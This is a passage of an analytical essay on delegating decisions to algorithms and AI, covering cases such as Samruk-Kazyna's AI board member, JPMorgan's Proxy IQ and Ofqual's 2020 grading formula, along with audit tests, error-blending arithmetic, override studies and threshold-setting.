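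The legal validity of SKAI's vote is doubtful. Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund pointed to a separate statute, under which its board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov (2025) argues in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that this provision determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and that the general law applies unless the special statute provides otherwise. His reading seems stronger, because the fund's would presumably let the government elect a company as a director too.

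The law forbids directors to delegate their functions, yet a person has to upload SKAI's papers and sign its ballot when the board votes by post. Ospanov, a lawyer, does not call the appointment unlawful, but he advises investors to seek written assurances of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision that SKAI took part in. A shareholder can challenge a decision, and so can a director who missed the meeting or voted against it. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a challenge would most likely have to come from a director.

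The number of human members affects how much SKAI's vote could matter. The board had six members just before SKAI joined on 26 September 2025, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). If all six voted and a simple majority was enough, SKAI would have broken any 3–3 tie. By May 2026 there were seven humans, and the exchange was reporting a board of "eight people", a count that includes SKAI. With seven humans voting, SKAI can change the result only by turning a 4–3 majority into a tie.

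No public evidence shows that it has done either. At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75 per cent in a year, with purchases reaching 721 billion tenge. The government's account of the meeting mentions no vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's reporting on 2025, records 21 meetings and 79 matters considered, but not how any member voted. It also lists four independent directors, and SKAI is not among them. Kazpravda's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), an account of a board meeting in August 2026, does not mention SKAI.

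SKAI may have cast dozens of votes, but boards seldom publish individual votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever disagreed with the prime minister. On the available evidence, it belongs under "formal only", and its formal authority is also open to challenge.

SKAI could gain real authority through means other than its vote. Samruk-Kazyna now uses the name for a wider set of tools, one of which supplies real-time production and financial figures from the fund's companies, and it is developing assistants for procurement, investment and legal work. If directors come to rely on SKAI for their facts, it will influence decisions even when its vote doesn't decide them. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has given an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer seat on its board, where it analyses live discussions and proposes solutions. Aiden may well have more influence over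 that board than SKAI has over Samruk-Kazyna's.

### JPMorgan's voting recommendations

Investment firms vote on matters such as directors and executive pay at the annual meetings of the companies whose shares they manage. Many rely on proxy advisers, outside firms that research the proposals and recommend how to vote. On 7 January 2026, Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* described an internal memo announcing that JPMorgan's asset managers would stop using proxy advisers for American companies.

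J.P. Morgan Asset Management planned to replace proxy advisors with an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ. The system would manage the votes, analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the memo, quoted in Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* explains that the managers would use the system's data to guide their votes. They therefore kept formal authority over the votes.

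How much real authority the portfolio managers kept depends on how closely they review the AI's recommendations. If 3,000 meetings each had ten items to vote on, spending five minutes on each item would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A large team could manage that, but it could also approve the recommendations in bulk. JPMorgan's arrangement is therefore either "neither" or "real only", and in both cases the bank chose it deliberately. The bank had previously relied on outside firms, so the portfolio managers may have lost some of their real authority long before the bank adopted the AI.

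### Tests that an auditor can check

After a scandal, a director has reason to describe the delegation in whatever way is convenient, so documents written beforehand are better evidence of what the director intended.

An auditor can start by looking for a decision to delegate, dated before the algorithm's output first affected anyone. A resolution signed two years later only approves a practice that developed without such a decision. The decision should also name the person or body that made it, who must have had the authority to do so. A purchasing office may have the authority to buy a fraud score but not to decide what caseworkers do with it, so its signature on the software contract is weak evidence of delegation.

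The stated scope should specify which judgment is delegated, in which cases, what effect the output has, and what officials may do instead of following it. An auditor can then detect drift by comparing that scope with the computer logs. At the second agency, the auditor would find that nobody has opened a file for months.

A record of the alternatives is probably the hardest of these documents to fake convincingly, because it should contain figures for options the decision-maker rejected. One of those options should be an improvement that needs no algorithm. Rama said in November 2026 that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31 per cent of Albanian procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent the previous year. If that is right, Albania got rid of most of them without an AI minister, and a serious case for Diella would have to show what it could add to further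 reforms of the same kind.

Finally, if a delegation has an end date, the decision-maker has to decide again whether to delegate. Without one, the delegation continues for as long as nobody pays attention to it, just as an accidental one does.

The three real cases do unevenly on these tests, judging by what the organisations and the press have made public.

| Test | Diella and tenders | SKAI's board vote | Proxy IQ |
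|---|---|---|---|
| **Dated decision** | September 2025 decree, but only on creating and running the system | Shareholder's decision, September 2025 | Memo reported in January 2026 |
| **Named decision-maker** | The prime minister | The government, as sole shareholder | The asset management division, with no individual named |
| **Stated scope** | Changed from choosing winners to supporting human decisions | A vote on the board, with no stated limits | Data and recommendations for votes at American companies |
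| **Alternatives considered** | None given | None given | Outside advisers, which the bank had used |
| **End date** | None given | Board terms last up to three years | None given |

SKAI does fairly well here, although nobody can show that it has influenced anything. These documents are evidence of intention, and measuring real authority requires a different check. Counting overrides is not enough, because caseworkers rarely override a score they have good reason to agree with. The second agency could hide the score from caseworkers on a random sample of files. Suppose their decisions match the score on 97 per cent of files when they can see it and 70 per cent when they cannot. The score is then changing at least 27 decisions in every hundred, and the director can ask whether anybody authorised that.

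### When a conscious choice is a bad one

A decision-maker can pass every one of these tests and still do harm. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, consulted the public on its A-level grading algorithm in 2020 and compared several versions before choosing one. The delegation was clearly deliberate, but Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades within a week of publishing them. A deliberate delegation can do more damage than an accidental one, because staff told to follow a bad rule will apply it more thoroughly than staff who slipped into using it.

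Delegating deliberately gives people a decision they can challenge, though it does not make the algorithm accurate or fair. Pupils who objected to their grades in 2020 knew which rule to complain about and which body had adopted it. A claimant at the second agency would struggle to challenge the policy of following the score, because officially there is no such policy.

Accidental delegation can also turn out well. If the second agency's score is better than its tired caseworkers, claimants may have gained from two years of drift. Switching it off overnight could hurt them, especially since the caseworkers are out of practice. The sensible response to a failed test is to compare the score with the alternatives, then either adopt it properly or withdraw it in stages. The drift was still risky, because the agency stopped reading the files without checking whether the score was any good.

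Agencies will learn what auditors look for. A competent official can draft a dated, time-limited resolution for almost any scheme in an afternoon, and the director may sign it without reading it, much as the caseworkers approve the score. Auditors can make this harder by asking the director to explain, without the supplier in the room, which alternative came closest to being chosen and what result would lead the agency to switch to it.

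## When an algorithm, an official or both together decide better

The closest alternative to an algorithm is usually the officials who already do the work. Economic models of delegation give a director a simple rule for choosing between them, based on how large each one's errors tend to be.

### The basic condition

Take the estimates of overpaid benefits again, and suppose that the harm from a mistake grows with its square, so that being wrong by 4 is four times as bad as being wrong by 2. The agency should then delegate the estimates if the algorithm's average squared error is smaller than the official's, that is, if

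(algorithm's bias)² + algorithm's variance < (official's bias)² + official's variance.

An unbiased official whose estimates have a standard deviation of 4 has an average squared error of 16. An algorithm with a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has an average squared error of 4 + 9 = 13, so the agency should use the algorithm. If the algorithm's bias is 3, its average squared error is 9 + 9 = 18, and the official should make the estimates. With a standard deviation of 3, the algorithm has the lower average squared error only if its bias is below √7, or about 2.6.

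In the economists' models, bias usually comes from an agent whose aims differ from the principal's. An algorithm has no aims, but training it to predict something other than what the agency cares about has much the same effect. The agency can remove a constant bias once it has measured it. Subtracting 2 from every estimate would cut the algorithm's error from 13 to 9. Biases are dangerous when nobody has measured them or when they differ between groups of cases.

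An algorithm can also have a lower average error than an official and still handle one group of cases badly. Suppose the algorithm's average error is 8 on ordinary claims, which are four-fifths of the total, and 33 on claims from self-employed people, while the official's is 16 on both. Delegating every claim gives an average error of 13, but delegating only the ordinary ones gives 9.6.

The agency could instead take a weighted average of the two estimates. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel. The best blend of the official and the algorithm with a bias of 2 puts 55 per cent of the weight on the algorithm and has an average squared error of only 7.2. Even the algorithm with a bias of 3, which is less accurate than the official, should get 47 per cent of the weight. The benefit mostly disappears if the official and the algorithm make the same mistakes. With a correlation of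 0.9 between their errors, the best blend with the algorithm with a bias of 2 has an error of 12.3, barely better than the 13 from using that algorithm alone.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

These calculations assume that the agency knows both error rates and that neither changes. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes a policy for changing the weight given to an AI's recommendation as evidence comes in. In its example, the AI recommends one investment portfolio, an independently validated "reference" process recommends another, and the firm holds a blend of the two.

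The firm first updates its belief about the state of the market. Suppose the market is either calm or in crisis, with a 10 per cent chance of switching each day. If the firm put the chance of a crisis at 10 per cent yesterday, it should put today's chance at 18 per cent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) before seeing the AI's estimate. The AI then reports a 60 per cent chance. To combine the two estimates using Bayes' rule, the firm multiplies its probability for each state by the AI's and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of a crisis is then 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.328), or about 25 per cent.

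The firm then calculates what the paper calls Belief-at-Risk, which is H × (1 + D) × C. H is the uncertainty of the belief, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split. D measures how far the belief has just moved, and C is the expected loss. If the loss is 0 on a calm day and 10 in a crisis, the move from 10 to 25 per cent raises Belief-at-Risk from about 0.5 to 2.2, assuming yesterday's belief had been stable. The policy penalises this risk in proportion to the weight on the AI. It also accounts for ordinary investment risk, departures from the reference process and the cost of human intervention, then picks the weight with the best expected result over time. The AI therefore generally loses authority when Belief-at-Risk rises.

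The paper simulated four kinds of AI, with 500 runs of each. These were the average annual growth rates:

| Simulated AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Adjusted blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy gives up 2.8 percentage points of growth when the AI is perfect and saves 8.1 points when the AI is fragile. In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, it came first under three of four conditions, but a rule that quickly falls back on the reference process did slightly better when the AI was persistently poor. The scoring favoured the policy because it penalised much the same things the policy was built to avoid. On investment performance alone, the policy tied for first place with a rule that follows the AI whenever the AI's confidence is high.

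Belief-at-Risk falls to zero when the firm is certain that a crisis has arrived, because the formula multiplies by uncertainty. An AI that is confidently wrong could therefore push the firm towards certainty and lower the penalty for following the AI. The paper proves that the AI gains no authority by reporting more confidence, but only if the AI's probabilities stay the same. The firm has to rely mainly on the AI's track record to guard against overconfident probabilities.

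A benefit agency would find the policy harder to apply than an investment firm does. It cannot partly stop an eviction, although it could delegate 60 per cent of its cases. It also learns more slowly, because an investment firm sees its returns every day, while nobody finds out whether a claim was honest unless somebody investigates it.

### What the track record can show

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The formulas were often very crude, but they weighed the same facts the same way every time.

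Meehl's kind of comparison requires the true outcome of every case. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues did not have this in their 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, because no one can know whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come back to court. If an algorithm would have released that defendant, no record shows whether it would have been right.

Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this by using differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases almost at random, so that both see similar people. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and picks 10 more to jail. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and their outcomes are all known. If fewer of them miss their court dates than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the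 strict judge. This method cannot test what would happen if people whom even the lenient judge jailed were released.

The team estimated that an algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates. These estimates came from simulations and relied partly on assumptions about defendants whom judges had jailed. Judges made all the actual decisions. A judge might also care about things the algorithm did not predict, or about how its errors fall on different groups.

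The first agency has a similar problem, because it learns almost nothing about claims below its threshold. It could fix this by investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims. Some honest claimants would then face an investigation just so the agency could gather data, so it should keep the sample small and the checks light.

### Diagnosis and job interviews

Researchers now make similar comparisons on much more complicated tasks. MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients, is the subject of an October 2026 paper in *Science* and of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A doctor or an AI decides which questions to ask, which tests to order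 and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what is requested.

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and in 22 per cent without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

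MAI-DxO was 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references, but only 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could look things up, as most doctors can. EconoTimes notes that the study compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. A health ministry would want to know how the system compares with the care a patient would otherwise get, which for a very rare disease probably includes a specialist.

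MAI-DxO also made no decisions about real patients, so the study cannot show whether anyone's health would improve. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Even so, a lead of 33 points on ordinary emergency cases is large enough that hospitals should test the system rather than wait for a perfect comparison.

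*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large experiment on job interviews that measured what happened to applicants afterwards. The researchers worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible and were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, according to a review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the human and AI groups.

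Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew this. The AI only conducted the interview, following the same guide as the recruiters and adapting its follow-up questions to each applicant's answers. Recruiters then considered each interview alongside a standardised test.

In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired from the AI group were no less productive, so the company does not seem to have made the extra hires by accepting weaker applicants.

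The researchers' explanation again involves variance, as in the delegation condition. When a company spreads interviews across many recruiters, differences in how they ask questions add noise to what it learns about applicants. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring. On one measure the difference was small, with 42 per cent of AI interviews and 39 per cent of human ones covering enough of the required topics and opening and closing properly.

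The experiment also changed whose interviews the recruiters reviewed. In the human group, they reviewed only interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they reviewed interviews they had not conducted. Recruiters gave the AI's applicants more medium scores and fewer low ones, with no change in the share of high scores. Perhaps the AI got better answers from weaker applicants, or perhaps recruiters are less harsh on applicants they have not just interviewed for half an hour. Adding a group in which recruiters reviewed their colleagues' interviews would help to separate these explanations. The company gained either way, but if the second explanation is right, it could get part of the benefit without an AI.

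The AI interviewer had technical trouble in 7 per cent of interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review its interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Still, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI when they had a choice.

### Accuracy and consistency

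An accuracy score does not show whether a system would give the same answer tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

How a decision-maker should handle a model's errors depends on their pattern. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each try. It will get ten tries in a row right only 74 per cent of the time, but asking each question five times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about one in 4,000. Another model might also be right 97 per cent of the time, but always fail the same 3 per cent of questions. Asking it again would not help, because it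 would give the same answer each time. The decision-maker would have to find out which questions it fails and give those to a person.

Two claimants who missed an appointment for the same reason may describe it differently. A model that accepts only one of their explanations treats them unequally, even if its average accuracy is excellent. Caseworkers do this too. An agency can compare the model and its caseworkers fairly by slipping reworded copies of old files into the work of both and checking how often each decides a copy differently from the original.

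### When overrides help

Officials usually accept or override an algorithm's output and seldom average it with their own estimate. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or introduces one, so overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong.

Caseworkers can find it hard to improve on an accurate algorithm by overriding it, because they reduce errors only if most of the outputs they override were wrong. Suppose an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 claims and caseworkers override it on 80. If 50 of those 80 outputs were wrong, total errors fall from 100 to 80. If 30 were wrong, errors rise to 120. Caseworkers who find 30 errors in 80 files are good at spotting trouble, since 80 files picked at random would contain only about 8, but they still add errors overall because the algorithm was right on the other 50.

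The 50 per cent threshold applies when both kinds of error are equally harmful. If wrongly investigating an honest claimant does three times as much harm as missing a fraudulent one, cancelling an investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance that the claimant is honest exceeds 25 per cent. So caseworkers with a mediocre record may still do good if they are allowed to override the algorithm only in the claimant's favour.

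Jabarian and Henkel note in their review of earlier research that judges often depart from algorithmic recommendations. In 2023 Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested whether such departures improved bail decisions, using statistical methods that account for researchers seeing outcomes only for released defendants. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

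Allowing every judge to override the algorithm, or forbidding every judge to, would therefore be a mistake for at least some of them. A court that let only the best judges override would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck, and it might have trouble explaining to the other judges why they had lost the power. Showing all judges how their past overrides turned out would be easier, but feedback alone might not turn the weaker judges into good ones.

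In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on combining people with AI. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of gains. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

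An agency that compares assisted caseworkers only with unassisted ones will therefore often see an improvement and conclude that its arrangement works, even though the algorithm alone would have done better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since become much more capable. If the pattern still holds, adding a person should now make decisions worse more often. But many of the experiments used participants with little experience of the task or the system, and officials might do better with practice.

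### Passing selected cases to a person

If people are bad at deciding when to overrule an algorithm, the agency can decide in advance which cases officials will see. Suppose officials are wrong on 15 per cent of cases. An algorithm that estimates its own chance of error can decide every case where that chance is below 15 per cent and send the rest to officials. If a human decision costs extra, the cut-off should be higher.

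An algorithm can usefully pass its uncertain cases to officials only if its estimates of its own errors are roughly right. When it reports a 5 per cent chance of error, it should be wrong about one time in twenty. The officials also have to do better than the algorithm on the cases they receive. If they are wrong on 15 per cent of all cases but on 40 per cent of the hard ones, passing them the hard ones may achieve little. Some cases are hard for everyone because the file doesn't contain the answer.

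Under the first agency's threshold, investigators instead review the claims with the highest scores, which are the ones the algorithm is most sure about. The doubtful claims have middling scores, mostly below the threshold. This may be a sensible way to use a small team of investigators, but the director shouldn't describe it as human review of difficult cases.

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky tested several ways of dividing fact-checking between people and an AI in a 2025 experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from the automation rather than from showing people the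 prediction.

Decision-makers could also withhold a decision when the system's answer is unstable or there is little evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested such requirements for AI assessments of job interviews. However, the interview answers were synthetic, and the same family of models wrote them and supplied most of the reference ratings. The experiment can show how the requirements behave, but agreement between related models is poor evidence that either is right. The study also did not examine real hiring.

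Selective referral misses the cases where the algorithm is confident but wrong, because no official sees them. The agency can send a random 1% of confident cases to officials who don't know the algorithm's answer. This would show how often such errors happen and keep officials in practice on ordinary cases.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

An official who receives an output still has to decide what to make of it. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers how people should respond to an AI system that is much better placed than they are to know the answer. On the view he calls AI Preemptionism, the output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that if the system has a better track record than the user, letting those reasons pull the user away from its answer will make the user less accurate.

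Lange rejects this view. The system may lack information that the user has, and its good record may lead the user to assume that it has already taken that information into account. A system that also influences what people read and believe can entrench its own mistakes, and it may not show the hesitation or incoherence that would reveal an unreliable human expert. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis also ends up with a conclusion she does not understand.

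He argues that people should treat the output as a strong reason to be weighed with their own. In practice, they should defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

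The calculation with blended estimates supports Lange against the track-record argument. The official's error was 16 and the algorithm's was 13, but a blend that gave the official 45 per cent of the weight had an error of 7.2. Ignoring a less accurate source wastes information if its mistakes differ from those of the better source. But blending works only with roughly the right weights, and the evidence on judges suggests that most people choose them badly. So although the track-record argument is a poor theory of evidence, it may be decent advice for most of the judges Angelova and her colleagues studied.

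Lange's fourth exception causes the most trouble in practice. A judge who overrides a risk score because the defendant seemed remorseful will sincerely believe she has information the algorithm lacked. She does, but that information may not predict anything. Lange's rule has no test for separating useful new evidence from vivid but useless detail, and an individual judge would struggle to apply one alone because she sees too few outcomes. The first two exceptions are easier to handle because the agency can check centrally where the system has proved reliable and whether it keeps making the same errors.

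An agency could use what its caseworkers know without relying on them to weigh it against the algorithm's score in each case. Caseworkers could record their own estimate before they see the score, and the agency could then combine the two using weights based on past results. Caseworkers would still have to read the files, which addresses Lange's worry that experts who always defer will lose their skills. This would take more staff time than letting the algorithm decide, so it makes sense only where the caseworkers' estimates add enough accuracy to justify that time.

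Lange is writing about what people should believe, but officials also have to act under rules. A caseworker at the first agency may think a claimant who scored 85 is honest but still send the claim to an investigator, because she has no reason for pulling it that the resolution allows. She has deferred in her decision without changing her mind. If she first writes her opinion in the file, which takes a minute, the director can check at the end of the year how often the investigators found that she was right.

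## Turning a judgment into a target, weights and a threshold

The first agency's caseworker has to send on a claimant she believes is honest because other people decided months earlier what the score would measure, how high it had to be, and which reasons would justify pulling a claim. These choices make up the specification, the rule that people give an algorithm to follow. Caseworkers used to make such choices file by file, often without noticing, whereas the people who write a specification make them once for everybody.

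### Target, data, weights and exceptions

An agency that wants a fraud score has to choose a target, the recorded fact that the algorithm will predict. Its files may show that an investigator alleged fraud, that a claimant repaid money, or that a court convicted someone, but they don't record whether a claimant was dishonest. A claimant who misread a form and paid the money back counts as a fraudster if the target is repayment, but not if it is conviction.

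Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compared what eight systems were meant to find out with what they predicted. Four of the eight were:

| System | What the decision-maker wants to know | What the system predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Allegheny Family Screening Tool** | Whether a child is at risk of maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
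| **COMPAS** | Whether a defendant is a risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| **ImpactPro** | How much medical care a patient needs | The cost of the patient's care |
| **Upstart** | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |

A patient who can't get to a doctor costs very little, however ill she is. ImpactPro could therefore predict costs perfectly and still direct help to the wrong patients.

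The choice of data matters as much. The Allegheny tool learned from records of public services, so it has little information about families who pay for therapy privately. Another algorithm, built to predict which patients would return to hospital, rated people with asthma as low-risk because they had done well after doctors tended to put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients' scores low. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns problems like these into questions for an agency to discuss and answer on the record when it considers building such a tool.

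Someone also has to decide how much each fact counts. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess did this in the 1920s. He chose 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, including their age, their offence and whether they had ever held a job, then scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. The method worked well, but it gave a past job the same weight as a clean record, and Burgess could have weighted them differently.

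When software learns the weights from data, people still choose which facts it may use. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that licenses teenage drivers by their predicted risk of an accident and finds that wealth and neighbourhood are strong predictors. Including them makes the predictions more accurate and denies licences to poorer teenagers. Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that predictions used to distribute social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, meaning reasons that people broadly accept as plausible grounds for acting. A teenager's neighbourhood would be unlikely to meet that standard as a reason to refuse a licence, however accurate the predictions were.

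Exceptions deal with facts that the data leave out. Recht retells an example from Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians with formulas. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this week he has broken his leg. A table of past Fridays still gives 90 per cent, while anyone who knows about the leg would put the chance near zero. An exception lets somebody act on such a fact. A narrowly worded exception will miss most of these facts, but a loose one will lead officials to treat too many cases as exceptional, as many of the judges who overrode their risk scores seem to have done.

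### The threshold

An official can't use a probability to decide what to do until someone has compared how bad the two possible errors are. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, F the loss from investigating an honest claimant (a false positive), and M the loss from missing a fraudulent claim (a false negative).

Investigating does harm only if the claimant is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving the claim alone does harm only if it is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × M. The agency should investigate when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

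p > F / (F + M).

If missing a fraud is four times as bad as investigating an honest person, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If investigating an honest person is four times as bad as missing a fraud, it is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

If 700 of 1,000 claims each have a 5 per cent chance of being fraudulent, 200 have a 30 per cent chance and 100 have a 90 per cent chance, 185 will be fraudulent on average.

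| | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a false positive to cost of a false negative** | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 |
| **Claims investigated** | 300 | 100 |
| **Honest claimants investigated** | 150 | 10 |
| **Fraudulent claims missed** | 35 | 95 |

The score is equally accurate in both columns. The first column has 140 more honest people under investigation because of an opinion about costs.

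The first agency's threshold is 80. If its scores are probabilities in per cent, the director is in effect treating the investigation of an honest claimant as four times as bad as missing a fraudulent one. Every threshold implies such a ratio, but the director may never have thought about it. Perhaps 80 was the setting in the supplier's demonstration, or the agency had staff for only 100 investigations and so the budget determined the ratio. Wang and colleagues observe that for most such systems there is no consensus on how to weigh the two errors. That is a reason for someone with the authority to set the ratio to write it down, so that a minister or a claimants' group can dispute it.

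The formula also assumes that the probabilities are right and that each type of error does the same harm in every case. An investigation that freezes payments does more harm to a family without savings. The probabilities can be wrong when a tool is used in a new place. According to Wang and colleagues, some American courts use a pre-trial score in areas where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the score. Its thresholds therefore led courts to detain too many people.

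### The 2020 A-level grades

English public documents record these choices in unusual detail for the A-level grades awarded in 2020. A levels are the exams most English university applicants take at 18. In March 2020 the pandemic closed schools, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams. On 31 March Williamson (2020), in *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, told Ofqual to issue calculated results based on schools' judgments of their pupils. He also told it to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it was fully committed to playing its part.

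The two instructions conflicted because schools' judgments added up to more high grades than usual. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, shows that teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Past research suggested that teachers were better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so for most classes Ofqual kept the rankings and replaced the grades.

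For each school, subject and grade, Ofqual calculated the share of pupils who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's earlier pupils who reached the grade. The national pattern linking exam results at 16 to A-level results gives the share who would be expected to reach it, which is q for this year's pupils and p for the earlier ones. (This p is not the probability of fraud.) The term r is the share of pupils whose results at 16 could be traced, using the lower of the figures for this year's pupils and earlier pupils. When r is low, the result depends almost entirely on the school's history.

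In a hypothetical school, 10 per cent of earlier pupils got the top grade. Earlier exam results predict a top-grade share of 20 per cent for this year's pupils and 15 per cent for their predecessors. Every pupil's results are traceable, so r is 1. The formula allots 10 + 1 × (20 − 15) = 15 per cent, or 3 pupils in a class of 20, and the top grade goes to the three the teachers ranked highest. If the teachers thought six pupils deserved it, the other three get a lower grade. If r were 0.4, the share would be 12 per cent, and two pupils would get the top grade.

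Exam boards then placed all pupils in a subject on a national scale of notional marks and moved the grade boundaries to bring national results close to the prediction for that subject. A pupil near a boundary could therefore gain or lose a grade because of this adjustment.

The formula also assigned failing results. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of a school's 89 earlier entries had received no grade. Before the national adjustment, the formula also gave no grade to the lowest-ranked of the current year's 35 pupils, however well that pupil might have done in an exam.

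Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of pupils. It took the harmonic mean of that year's entries and the school's past entries in the subject, an average that is closer to the smaller number. The teachers' grades stood if this mean was below 5, and the formula alone applied if it was above 15. Ofqual blended the two for values in between. A class of 8 with 24 past entries has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30 per cent.

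Because teachers' grades were generous, this exception helped small classes. The share of A and A* grades exceeded the statistical prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and by 0.4 points in mathematics. The same share rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, and class size probably explains part of the difference. Ofqual had foreseen the generosity and could have cancelled it out nationally by marking down larger classes, but decided that this would be unfair to the pupils in them. Choosing between these two kinds of unfairness required a value judgment rather than a statistical one, and Ofqual's was defensible.

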